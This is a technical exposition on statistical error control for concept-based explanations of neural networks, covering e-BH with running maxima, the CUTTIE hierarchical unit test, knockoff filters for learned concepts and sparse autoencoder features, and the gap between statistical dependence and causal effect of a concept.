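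For example, in a fair game where wealth starts at 1, moves in tiny steps and eventually dies out, the maximum wealth reaches any level $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x$. Even if we cap this maximum at 400, its average is $1 + \ln 400 \approx 7$, but an e-value's average must be at most 1.

There is a good reason to consider each concept's past wealth as well as its current wealth. Suppose an analyst tests "stick" and "tail" at $\alpha = 0.05$, so that e-BH needs one concept to have a wealth of at least 40 or both to have at least 20. After 300 photographs, "stick" is at 25 and "tail" at 15. After 400, "stick" is at 15 and "tail" at 25. e-BH rejects nothing at either point, although each concept has passed 20. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that researchers should never regret having gathered more data, and that multiple testing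 should therefore use running maxima.

But they show that e-BH can exceed its target FDR when it uses running maxima. Their counterexample has two true null hypotheses and $\alpha = 0.05$. Both wealths first jump together to 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise fall to zero. After a jump, each round has three equally likely outcomes. Either both wealths halve, or one of the two doubles while the other halves. The wealths can never both be at 20 in the same round, but they can each reach 20 at different times, and e-BH with running maxima then rejects both hypotheses. In a simulation, the FDR was about 1.08 times the target.

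The counterexample does not show that the greedy procedure fails, because that procedure rejects nothing until one wealth reaches 40. When every null hypothesis is true, each wealth has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of ever reaching $m/\alpha$, so the chance that the greedy procedure rejects any hypothesis is at most $\alpha$.

The gap appears when some concepts do matter. Rejecting them lowers the threshold for the rest, and an unimportant concept's wealth may have passed the lower threshold at an earlier step. Ville's inequality makes the reciprocal of a running maximum a valid p-value, so the FDR bound for p-values with arbitrary dependence still applies. With 20 concepts at $\alpha = 0.05$, it limits the FDR to 0.18. If the wealth processes are independent, e-BH with running maxima keeps its original guarantee, because it is then the Benjamini–Hochberg rule applied to independent p-values.

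The excess may be small in practice. Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated 200 correlated hypotheses with 2,000 observations each, and the FDR of e-BH with running maxima stayed below its target. They attribute this to e-BH being very conservative.

### Ways to restore the guarantee

Tavyrikov and colleagues suggest adjusters, functions that turn a running maximum back into an e-value by shrinking it. One example is

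$$A(M) = \sqrt{M} - 1.$$

The adjustment reduces a running maximum of 140 to 10.8, and an adjusted value of 20 requires a running maximum of 441. In the paper's simulation, the adjusted procedure had appreciably less power.

For a typical list of concepts, treating the reciprocals of the maxima as p-values and dividing $\alpha$ by the factor for arbitrary dependence requires smaller maxima than the square-root adjuster does. With 20 concepts, the first rejection needs a maximum of about 1,440 instead of about 161,000, and rejecting all 20 needs maxima of 72 instead of 441.

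The analyst can also avoid using running maxima by stopping each test when its wealth reaches $m/\alpha$, the highest threshold it could need, or when the photographs run out. She then applies e-BH to the final wealths, which always rejects the null hypothesis for any concept that reached $m/\alpha$. This seems the best default when the number of photographs is fixed.

If the level is fixed in advance, the averaging procedure for the FWER can use the highest past value of the average wealth without a correction. The average wealth of a group of concepts is itself a wealth process, so Ville's inequality applies to its maximum over time. The analyst must average the wealth before taking the maximum, since averaging the separate maxima does not control the FWER, as Tavyrikov and colleagues show. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, add adjusters to this kind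 of test so that the guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses the level after seeing the data.

### Stopping several tests together

Using current wealth instead of running maxima still leaves a problem with when the analyst stops. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that a wealth process is fair relative to a particular history. A test of "stick", for example, is fair to a bettor who knows only the earlier data for "stick". If the analyst stops all the tests once e-BH has rejected ten hypotheses, her decision also depends on the data for every other concept, and those data may help predict the next data for "stick".

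This could easily happen if the software shuffles the same 800 photographs separately for each concept. By round 200, the test of "tail" has already used photographs that the test of "stick" will reach later. A stopping rule that depends on the "tail" test can then use information about later rounds of the "stick" test, so the wealth for "stick" may no longer be an e-value when the tests stop.

Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring each round's outcomes to be independent of all earlier data from every test, given that round's inputs. Independent photographs meet this requirement if every test uses them in the same order. Otherwise, the analyst can stop at a fixed round or use the p-value correction for running maxima, which limits each test's wealth at every round, regardless of when the analyst stops.

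### Searching a layer from the top down

Lists of concepts are much shorter than network layers, which may contain hundreds of strongly correlated units. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* presents CUTTIE (Cluster-tree Unit Top-down Testing of Independence with Error control), a procedure for testing such layers. It starts with the whole layer and narrows the search to smaller groups of units, controlling the FWER throughout.

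The procedure needs a fixed network and two samples that played no part in its training.

1. On the first sample, compute a score for each unit and input, such as the unit's activation. Merge the most strongly correlated units into clusters, then merge the clusters, until a tree connects single units to the whole layer.
2. On the second sample, test the whole layer at level $\alpha$.
3. After a rejection, test the two clusters into which the rejected one splits. Test a cluster of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$ at level
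$$\alpha\,\frac{|C|}{M}.$$
4. Go down each branch until a test fails to reject or the branch ends in a single unit.

With 64 units and $\alpha = 0.05$, CUTTIE tests a cluster of 16 units at level 0.0125 and an individual unit at level 0.00078. If each cluster splits in half, CUTTIE must reject six null hypotheses in a row before it tests an individual unit.

The null hypothesis for a cluster $C$ is

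$$H_{0,C}: Y \perp S_C \mid S_{-C},$$

where $Y$ is the measured outcome, $S_C$ contains the scores of the units in the cluster and $S_{-C}$ contains those of all other units in the layer. A rejection means that the cluster carries information about the outcome that the rest of the layer does not. CUTTIE tests this with a version of the generalized covariance measure for several units and outcomes, but any valid test of conditional independence would work.

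### Why the error rate stays below its limit

Any falsely rejected cluster in the tree either is or lies inside one of the largest true-null clusters, meaning clusters whose null hypotheses are true and that are not part of a bigger cluster with a true null hypothesis. CUTTIE tests a smaller cluster only after rejecting the one that contains it, so it can make a false rejection only if it falsely rejects at least one of these largest clusters.

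Two clusters in a tree either don't overlap or one contains the other. The largest ones with true null hypotheses therefore don't overlap, and their sizes add up to at most $M$. The probability of a false rejection is at most the sum of their levels,

$$\sum_C \alpha\,\frac{|C|}{M} \le \alpha.$$

If there are two such clusters, with 16 and 8 of the 64 units, the limit is $0.0125 + 0.00625 \approx 0.019$.

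This argument holds under any dependence between the tests, but the analyst must fix the tree before computing p-values. Building the tree from the test data could produce clusters that look important by chance. The p-values must also be valid, and those from the generalized covariance measure are only approximately valid, when samples are large and the regressions are accurate.

### Correlated units

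Two units that detect nearly the same pattern reduce power in the same way as "stripes" and "striped" on a list of concepts. CUTTIE tests the pair as a cluster and conditions only on the units outside it, so neither unit masks the other's contribution. If the test rejects the null hypothesis for the pair but not for either unit, the analyst learns that the pair carries information but can't tell from the data which unit is responsible.

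A single unit is no easier to detect with the hierarchy than with a Bonferroni correction, because it is tested at the same level and the clusters above it must also pass their tests. The tree also groups units by pairwise correlation. If one unit is the average of ten independent units with equal variance, its correlation with each is 0.32, so the tree may put it on a different branch from some of them. The test of that unit then conditions on units that together largely determine it.

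The researchers suggest extending CUTTIE from units to directions in activation space, which would include concept vectors. With 20 concepts, an analyst could test "stripes" and "striped" together at level 0.005, then each alone at 0.0025. This would handle near-duplicates better than removing one by hand.

### Activations and relevance scores

CUTTIE can use two kinds of score. An activation score measures how strongly a unit responds to an input. In the DNA networks, it is the unit's strongest response anywhere in the sequence. A relevance score measures how much the unit contributes to the output for a particular class. The researchers compute it with Concept Relevance Propagation, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working backward.

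When CUTTIE tests activations, it can select units that the network ignores. Relevance scores prevent this, because a unit that contributes nothing to any output always scores zero, and CUTTIE removes it before testing.

The researchers showed the difference in a simulation with 32 motifs, which are short DNA patterns. They inserted each motif into random DNA sequences with probability 0.3 and built a network with one detector unit per motif. Sixteen of the motifs affected the simulated four-class outcome. The network used 16 units, but only half of them detected motifs that affected the outcome.

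| Units | Motif affects the outcome | Network uses the unit | Found with activations | Found with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9–16 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 17–24 | no | yes | no | no |
| 25–32 | no | no | no | no |

Units 17–24 represent shortcuts, features that the network relies on although they carry no information about the outcome. Neither score detects them, because both tests use the measured outcome. This is useful for a biologist who wants to know which of the network's patterns reflect real biology, but it is a serious limitation for an auditor, who may be looking for exactly these units. Replacing the measured outcome with the network's own output would make the shortcuts detectable.

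### Results of the simulation

Each experiment ran 200 times with between 200 and 4,000 sequences, half for building the tree and half for testing it. CUTTIE's FWER stayed close to 0.05 in every scenario. In the basic scenario, its power approached 1 with 2,000 or more sequences and was lowest for single units.

The baseline for CUTTIE was to choose the units with the highest average scores. This selected at least one wrong unit in almost every repetition and found only about half of the right ones. In one run with relevance scores, five of the baseline's eight choices were shortcuts, while CUTTIE found exactly units 1–8. But the baseline could do no better than chance in this experiment, because the real and irrelevant units were designed to have the same average scores. In a trained network, the units with the highest relevance may tend to be the most informative.

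The scenarios with correlated motifs are more revealing:

- When some shortcuts had a correlation of 0.5 with motifs that mattered, testing each unit without conditioning on the others almost always produced a false rejection. CUTTIE kept its error rate.
- When pairs of real motifs had a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE found almost every pair at all sample sizes. Testing each unit given all the others, with a Bonferroni correction, needed at least 2,000 sequences to do as well. To identify single units reliably, CUTTIE needed at least 2,000 sequences with activations and 4,000 with relevance scores.

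In the first of these scenarios, CUTTIE with relevance scores also selected four shortcuts when it had 2,000 or more sequences. These shortcuts were correlated with real motifs whose units the network ignored. CUTTIE had removed the ignored units, so the shortcuts carried information that no remaining unit did. The null hypotheses were therefore false and rejecting them was correct, even though the shortcuts' own motifs had no effect on the outcome.

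The simulation is an easy test of error control because the outcomes are sums of motif effects and nearly all the relationships the regressions must estimate are linear, as the regressions assume. Units in a trained network depend on each other in more complicated ways, and errors in the regressions can then cause false rejections.

### Application to zebrafish DNA

The researchers also applied CUTTIE to their trained zebrafish network, which has 352 units in five layers and predicts how accessible a 512-letter stretch of DNA is in each of 12 types of embryonic cell. Accessibility is mostly similar across cell types, so they subtracted the average over cell types and tested for information about the differences. They used relevance scores and tested each layer at a level of 0.005, which limits the FWER over all five layers to 0.025.

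CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units. To find out which cell types each unit distinguishes, the researchers built a second tree that groups similar cell types and ran the search once for each group. They reserved half of the error budget for differences among all 12 types and divided the rest equally among the ten smaller groups. For a smaller group, each of the 128 units in the first layer is tested at a level of about 0.000002. Strong effects could still pass because the test data consisted of 18,000 stretches of DNA.

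The selected units agreed with known biology. Most units in the first layer were specific to one cell type, and some matched motifs of proteins with known roles in those cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the embryo's inner layer. However, the error guarantee covers only the selection of units, not their matches to motifs. The researchers matched each unit's pattern to the closest of 1,019 motifs in a database, and the closest motif can still be a poor match.

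The guarantee is also less secure here than in the simulation. The DNA came from two chromosomes that the researchers had used to choose which saved version of the network to keep, though not to fit its weights. The test data were therefore not fully independent of the network, although this probably had little effect. The p-values also assume independent observations, but stretches of DNA from the same region may resemble each other. The researchers selected the 1,500 stretches most specific to each cell type, so the findings may not hold across the genome.

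## Selecting concepts with knockoffs

The knockoff filter compares all the concepts on a list at once, whereas procedures such as e-BH and CUTTIE combine the results of separate tests. It controls the FDR without computing a p-value or an e-value for any concept. Barber and Candès developed it for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). Candès and colleagues extended it to outcomes that depend on the variables in any way, provided the model-X assumption holds.

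### How the filter works

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a concept value. For each photograph, the analyst generates a knockoff $\tilde{Z}_j$ of every concept value $Z_j$ without looking at the outcome. The knockoffs must have the swap property, which means that exchanging any set of concepts with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. With three concepts, for example, swapping the second and third requires

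$$(Z_1, Z_2, Z_3, \tilde{Z}_1, \tilde{Z}_2, \tilde{Z}_3) \overset{d}{=} (Z_1, \tilde{Z}_2, \tilde{Z}_3, \tilde{Z}_1, Z_2, Z_3).$$

The conditional randomization test has a weaker requirement because it replaces one concept at a time. Knockoffs must also relate to each other as the real values do. Suppose "tail" and "paws" have normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.8. If the analyst draws a new value for "tail" given "paws" and, separately, a new value for "paws" given "tail", the two new values have a correlation of only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. Candès and colleagues therefore draw the knockoffs one after another, each from its concept's distribution given the real values of the other concepts and the knockoffs already drawn.

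If the concept values are jointly normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the analyst can draw all the knockoffs in one step. The knockoffs have the same covariances as the real values, both among themselves and with the other concepts. The covariance between a concept and its own knockoff is $\Sigma_{jj} - s_j$, so a larger $s_j$ makes the knockoff less like the original. With $s_j = 0$ the knockoff is an exact copy, which has the swap property but is useless for comparison.

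The filter then has three steps.

1. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from all the concepts and all the knockoffs. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
2. For each concept, subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the concept's own coefficient:
$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde{b}_j|.$$
3. Select every concept with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t > 0$ among the sizes $|W_j|$ that satisfies
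$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

If a concept is conditionally independent of the outcome given the others, swapping it with its knockoff flips the sign of $W_j$ but does not change the distribution of the data. An unimportant concept is therefore as likely to have $W_j \le -t$ as $W_j \ge t$, so the analyst can estimate the number of false selections by counting the concepts with $W_j \le -t$.

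Suppose nine concepts have $W$ = 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, −2 and 1, and the target $q$ is 0.2.

| $t$ | Concepts with $W_j \ge t$ | Concepts with $W_j \le -t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |

The smallest threshold with a ratio of at most 0.2 is 3, so the filter selects seven concepts.

The filter needs the 1 in the numerator to control the FDR. If no concept matters, the $W_j$ with the largest absolute value is positive half the time. Whenever it is positive, a filter without the 1 selects at least that concept, so the FDR is at least 0.5. Candès and colleagues prove that the version without the 1 controls a modified error rate, which adds $1/q$ to the number of selections in the denominator. At $q = 0.1$, a list whose only concept is false has an error share of 1/11 under this definition, so the guarantee is weak for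 short lists.

The first step can use any measure of importance, such as one from a random forest or a neural network, as long as swapping a concept with its knockoff flips the sign of $W_j$. A poor measure only reduces power. The analyst fits the model only once, whereas randomization tests for 20 concepts can take thousands of redraws. But knockoffs are random, so a second run on the same photographs may select different concepts.

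### At least ten selections or none

Because of the added 1, the ratio is always at least 1 divided by the number of selected concepts. The filter must therefore select at least $1/q$ concepts or none. At $q = 0.1$, the smallest possible nonempty selection is ten concepts. In the example above, the lowest ratio is 0.14, so the filter selects nothing at $q = 0.1$, even though seven concepts did much better than their knockoffs.

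This is a serious limitation for concept tests, which often use short lists. With 20 concepts and $q = 0.05$, the filter must select all 20 or none. With the 14 concepts that Teneggi and Sulam tested per photograph, it could never select any at that level. e-BH and the Bonferroni rule can both reject a single hypothesis.

Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this the threshold phenomenon. They simulated 200 clinical trials with five drugs each, in which only ten of the 1,000 drug effects were real. At a target FDR of 0.2, the knockoff filter found far more of the real effects than the Benjamini–Hochberg rule did, but at 0.1 and below it failed. Their remedy, calibrated knockoffs, keeps every concept that the filter selects and tests each of the others again. It sets the thresholds of these extra tests according to how much of the permitted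 FDR the filter leaves unused.

Near-duplicates also reduce power. The simplest construction gives every knockoff the same $s$, which can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If all values have variance 1, and "stripes" and "striped" have a correlation of 0.98, that eigenvalue is at most 0.02 and $s$ is at most 0.04. Every concept on the list, even an unrelated one such as "water", then has a correlation of at least 0.96 with its knockoff. Candès and colleagues describe another construction that chooses each $s_j$ separately, so two near-duplicates need not affect the rest of the list.

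### Knockoffs for learned concepts

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, made an early attempt to apply the knockoff filter to concepts. They studied classifiers in which one network turns an image into concept values and a linear model predicts the class from them. They trained the network on one part of the data and ran the filter on the rest, so the labels used for selection had not influenced the concepts. The outcome variable was the true class label rather than the classifier's prediction.

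Xu and colleagues learned the concepts in two ways and used a different kind of knockoff for each. Variational autoencoders learn, without annotations, to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Training pushes these numbers towards independent normal distributions, so they used Gaussian knockoffs, which match only means and covariances. Concept bottleneck models learn from human annotations, and their concept values can have any distribution. For these, they trained a neural network to generate "deep knockoffs" that approximately satisfy the swap property. Sawaya (2025) points out in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* that the FDR guarantee needs further justification when the generator is learned, such as a bound on how far its output departs from the swap property.

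To measure error rates, Xu and colleagues needed labels with known causes. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no annotations, and computed artificial labels from the concept values. They gave a few randomly chosen concepts nonzero weights, and the label depended on the sign of their weighted sum plus noise. At $q = 0.1$, the filter kept the average FDR over ten trials below the target for both kinds of concepts, and its power rose with the size of the weights. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which selects every concept with a nonzero coefficient, exceeded the target in most settings.

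With real labels, the filter selected more than 80% of the concepts in tasks that included recognising handwritten digits that the researchers had coloured and predicting gender in CelebA. In the digit task, the selected concepts included some that seemed to represent colour and brightness, which Xu and colleagues considered false positives. But if the knockoffs were valid, no more than about 10% of selections should be false on average, so most of the selected concepts must have carried some information about the label. Xu and colleagues say the share was high because all learned concepts depend on the label to some extent. A learned variable that mainly controls colour may also slightly change a digit's shape.

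To get shorter lists, they added a penalty during training that pushes the coefficients of the final linear model towards zero. The share of concepts selected fell as the penalty grew. In the gender task, a strong penalty also led to a gap in accuracy between a model that used only the selected concepts and one that used all the concepts. The filter often selected "no beard" and "wearing earrings", but also "young" and "blond hair".

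This solution changes the classifier, not the test. It may suit a developer who is building a new model and wants it to use few concepts. An auditor can't use it because the model being audited is fixed.

### Zero coefficients and conditional independence

The second theorem of Xu and colleagues states that their procedure keeps the FDR at or below $q$ when "unimportant" means having a coefficient of zero in the best linear predictor of the label. With $Z$ as the list of concept values, these coefficients are

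$$\beta = E[ZZ^\top]^{-1} E[ZY].$$

The model-X guarantee is for a different null hypothesis, that a concept is conditionally independent of the label. It implies the theorem's bound only if this hypothesis holds for every concept with a zero coefficient.

Suppose brightness is normally distributed with mean zero, and the darkest 5% and brightest 5% of photographs are labelled "badly exposed". Brightness completely determines the label, but its best linear coefficient is zero because the two extremes cancel out. If the filter selects brightness, the selection is false by the theorem's definition but correct by the model-X definition.

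The sign of $W$ for brightness is not a fair coin flip either. With an independent knockoff and many photographs, the estimated coefficient of brightness varies around zero about twice as much as the knockoff's, so it is larger in absolute value about 70% of the time. If we count such a concept as unimportant, the usual proof of FDR control does not cover it. How much this raises the FDR depends on how many such concepts are on the list.

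When a label follows a linear model with independent noise, the two definitions agree as long as no concept is perfectly predictable from the others, the same condition given earlier for bottleneck models. For logistic regression and similar models, the concept values must also be jointly normal. The artificial CelebA labels came from a model of this kind, and the autoencoder's concept values were roughly normal, so that part of the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference between the definitions.

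The formula also treats the label as a number. This makes sense for two classes, but with ten classes, numbering them in a different order could change which coefficients are zero.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

Knockoffs have also reached language models, where the candidates are usually features that no one has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations $h$ of one layer as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few features active at a time. Its encoder $u$ computes the features and its decoder $v$ reconstructs the activations from them. Training minimises

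$$E\left[\lVert h - v(u(h)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert u(h) \rVert_1\right],$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises large or numerous feature activations. Many of the resulting features respond to something a human can recognise, such as a particular word or a grammatical structure.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested features from a 32,768-feature autoencoder for the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model and kept the 512 features with the highest average absolute activation, or "energy". The outcome was each sentence's human label, positive or negative, so the test concerned the information in the features and not the language model's predictions.

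Enkhbayar generated Gaussian knockoffs with the same $s$ for every feature, using a covariance matrix estimated from the same sentences. The importance measure came from a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on all 1,024 variables. At $q = 0.1$, the filter selected 129 features with a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features could have had $W \le -0.158$, because 12 would have made the ratio 13/129, just above 0.1.

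Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the filter may have missed features. Its power could well have been low here, since using the same $s$ for hundreds of correlated features can produce knockoffs that are nearly copies of the originals. The FDR is also an average over repetitions, and this was a single run with one random seed, so the proportion of false selections among these 129 could exceed 10%, even though Enkhbayar suggests researchers could report 10% as the maximum.

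Enkhbayar also cites as evidence that the average $W$ of the selected features was 5.4 times the average magnitude of $W$ among the rest. Some separation is inevitable because the filter selects features with a large $W$. If all 512 values were normal noise, the average of the top quarter would still be about twice the average magnitude of the others.

Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative values, which reach −0.445, as signs of misleading features. But if the knockoffs are valid, about half of all irrelevant features with a nonzero $W$ should have a negative $W$, and the filter relies on this to estimate its errors.

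### Gaussian knockoffs for mostly inactive features

One of the selected features was nonzero in only 5.2% of the sentences. Gaussian knockoffs of such a feature are almost never exactly zero and can be negative, which sparse autoencoder activations normally can't be. Swapping the feature with its knockoff therefore changes the joint distribution, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. Enkhbayar describes the normal distribution as a surrogate but also says that the method doesn't need to assume normality, which is true of exact knockoffs but not of the Gaussian knockoffs used here.

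*Knockoffs for the Mass* (Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) shows that the filter can fail to control the FDR, even in simple settings, if the assumed distribution of the variables is too crude. A more flexible model improves control.

This can happen with the photographs with exposure labels. Add a concept called "extreme lighting", whose value is the square of brightness plus some noise. Once brightness is known, this concept gives no further information about the label, so it is unimportant by the model-X definition. But a linear model gives it a large coefficient, because brightness itself is useless in a linear model. An exact knockoff would also have to follow the square of brightness, and would predict the label just as well. But brightness and its square are uncorrelated, so a Gaussian knockoff does not reproduce their relation and can be pure noise. With enough photographs,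 $W$ for "extreme lighting" will almost certainly be large and positive.

Gaussian knockoffs can still work well for features that are far from normal. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, prove that these knockoffs control the FDR in large samples for some importance measures that depend only on means and covariances, such as the correlation between a feature and the outcome. For an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others, this correlation and that of its knockoff approximately follow the same normal distribution in large samples, even if the feature takes only the values 0 and 1, so $W$ is about equally likely to be positive or negative. In their simulations with binary features and a target FDR of 0.2, the actual FDR was between 0.12 and 0.22.

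Their proofs do not cover Enkhbayar's analysis, which used penalised logistic regression on yes-or-no labels. The proofs include the coefficients of ordinary least squares and of a corrected version of the lasso, but only when the outcome follows a linear model. They also require a growing number of strong effects and limits on how the features depend on each other. Still, the result suggests that the normal approximation may do little harm for features active in a few hundred sentences. For a feature active in only four or five, the correlation would be far from normal.

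Fan and colleagues conjecture that if an importance measure uses more than means and covariances, the knockoffs must also match more than means and covariances. If so, the problem also affects the method in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026), which measures importance with a neural network's weights but uses knockoffs that match only covariances.

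Better models of the features are available. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues model the data as a mixture of normal distributions. For each data point, they sample a component that may have generated it, then use that component to sample a Gaussian knockoff. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) models counts that include many zeros, such as those of gut bacteria. It gives each variable a distribution with extra probability at zero and links the variables through a Gaussian copula, which gives them the dependence structure of a normal distribution. A similar approach could work for feature activations, with a continuous distribution in place of the count distribution.

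Sawaya trains neural networks on separate parts of the data and compares the gradients of their outputs with respect to each feature, instead of using knockoffs. But the proof assumes that certain rotations of the data leave its distribution unchanged. This excludes discrete or multimodal features, and probably also activations that are mostly zero and otherwise positive.

### The effect of choosing 512 features first

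Enkhbayar preselected features using only their activations, not the labels, so the preselection could not favour features that matched the labels by chance. Choosing the 512 features most correlated with sentiment in the same sentences would have broken the guarantee. Some features may still have been preselected because their activations were unusually high in these particular sentences, which need not be true of their knockoffs. With 4,096 sentences the effect is probably negligible, and ranking the features on separate text would remove it.

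The preselection changes the null hypothesis, because each feature now has to add information beyond what the other 511 on the list provide, rather than the other 32,767. A common feature may therefore count as important only because it carries information about a rarer one that was left off the list, as "stick" did when "paws" was missing. Testing the full set could leave almost nothing to detect, because the autoencoder computes all the features from the same, much smaller set of activations.

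Ranking by energy also favours features that are active in many sentences, although a rare feature can be highly informative. The feature that was active in 5.2% of sentences, for example, had the third-highest $W$. The ranking may have excluded even rarer features with a clear relation to sentiment before the test.

An analyst could check the whole procedure by repeating the CelebA experiment with these features. The analyst would keep the real activations, choose some features at random, compute artificial labels from those features and run the filter many times. The average share of selections outside the chosen set would show how well Gaussian knockoffs control the FDR for activations like these. In some runs, the labels should depend nonlinearly on the features, since a linear rule could miss failures like the one with "extreme lighting". The analyst could also use the same knockoffs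 to test the language model's own predictions, because generating knockoffs does not involve the outcome.

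## Whether a significant concept is one the model uses

Suppose an analyst tests whether a melanoma classifier's output is independent of the concept "ruler" and rejects at the 0.05 level. If the two were independent, a valid test would reject at most 5% of the time. A dermatologist who reads the result will probably take it to mean that the classifier uses rulers, and that erasing the ruler from a photograph would change the diagnosis. That conclusion requires three things that the test's error rate does not cover: the concept vector must represent rulers, the dependence must not come from a concept the analyst did not list, and the ruler itself must affect the output.

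### A vector may not represent its name

The tested variable is a number computed from a vector that the analyst has named. In the synthetic images of Nicolson and colleagues, "red" scored high for a class of striped triangles because triangles were the only red shapes. In another version of the images, red and triangles always appeared together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were then almost as similar to each other as vectors computed repeatedly for a single concept, so no test on them could distinguish colour from shape. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often pointed partly in opposite directions. A vector for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green", and a significant result for "red" could come from a network that responds to blue.

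A concept vector also depends on the negative images, those without the concept, that it is trained against. Nicolson and colleagues found in their melanoma experiment that vectors trained against random images were barely better than guessing, so they replaced the random images with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". They suspect this happened because the two concepts had the same negative images, and they concluded that the scores from these vectors were not interpretable either.

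The vector for "dark borders" mainly represented dark borders at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example images, with no change to the network, made the vectors for possible confounders more accurate, and their scores became significant in more layers.

An analyst can check whether a concept vector is named correctly by using annotated images that were not used to build it. The concept value should separate images with the concept from images without it, even among images that share a correlated concept. If the value for "red" can't distinguish red triangles from blue ones, the name is wrong.

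### Concepts missing from the list

A concept can be significant because it carries information about another concept that the analyst left off the list, as "stick" did when "paws" was missing. Scoring concepts one at a time leaves out all the others. *ICON decomposition* shows how much this omission can distort an audit.

Researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a microscope lens artifact. They inserted the artifact into nine audit sets, where its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94, and scored its importance in the network's last two layers. With a linear probe, which measures how well a linear model can predict the concept from a layer, the artifact's score rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Its TCAV scores fluctuated but stayed high, while its ICON score stayed below 1%.

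They also tested whether a second network used a timestamp that appeared in none of its training images. This network had learned to use the microscope artifact. As the timestamp's correlation with the artifact rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the probe's score also rose, and the rescaled TCAV score fluctuated between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets. ICON's score again stayed below 1%.

The researchers assume that an artifact has zero true importance if it was absent from the network's training data, but a dark ring around a photograph could change the output of a network trained without one. Their experiment still shows how correctly rejecting a null hypothesis can mislead. If most melanoma photographs in an audit set contain the artifact, an accurate classifier's output is statistically dependent on the artifact, so the global null hypothesis is false. A test should reject it even if the classifier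 responds only to the lesion.

ICON divides the variance in a layer's activations among the concepts in three steps.

1. Find combinations of concepts and the true class that vary most strongly with the activations, using a method called partial least squares.
2. Compute the share of the layer's variance that each combination explains.
3. Divide this share among the original concepts by adding them to a regression one at a time, starting with the concept that has the largest weight in the combination.

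ICON therefore assigns variance that two concepts share to the stronger one. One of the paper's seven baselines instead splits shared variance evenly by averaging over the possible orders of entry. In ICON, the shares of the concepts, the true class and an unexplained remainder add up to 1.

In simulated images with known causes, giving irrelevant concepts a correlation of up to 0.6 with relevant ones raised the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON had the lowest error in the internal layers, but for the final output, the drop in explained variance after removing a concept was slightly more accurate. A drawback of giving shared variance to the stronger concept is that when a network uses two correlated concepts, the weaker one can score near zero.

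ICON has no null hypothesis or cut-off and does not limit how often it produces false positives, which the paper defines as concepts that receive appreciable importance although the representation does not depend on them. To test concepts in a network that predicts age from brain scans, the researchers used the generalized covariance measure. They tested eight highly ranked concepts on 3,738 people, conditioning each test on age and the other seven concepts. Three were significant: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. ICON assigned each of them at most 0.4% of the prediction's variance, compared with about 77% for age, so a significant concept can explain almost none of the output. The researchers chose the eight concepts from a list of 30 using largely the same people, so correcting for all 30 would have been safer. All three results had p-values below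 0.001 and would pass that correction.

The 30 concepts and age left about 22% of the prediction's variance unexplained. This remainder may reflect missing concepts or nonlinear relationships, and ICON can't separate the two. Even a small remainder would not prove that the list is complete, because a listed concept can be credited with variance due to an unlisted concept that correlates with it.

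### Dependence and the effect of a change

Even with the right vector and a complete list, dependence is different from the effect of changing a concept. In the invented dog photographs, the average score was 0.79 with a stick and 0.44 without one, so

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid Z = 1] - E[\hat{Y} \mid Z = 0] = 0.35.$$

If someone pasted a stick into every photograph or erased it from every photograph, leaving the rest of the picture alone, no score would change:

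$$E[\hat{Y} \mid \text{do}(Z = 1)] - E[\hat{Y} \mid \text{do}(Z = 0)] = 0.$$

The notation $\text{do}(Z = 1)$ means setting the concept to 1, whereas $Z = 1$ means selecting the photographs where it is already 1. Conditioning on tail and paws also makes the first difference zero here, but only because those two concepts completely determine the score.

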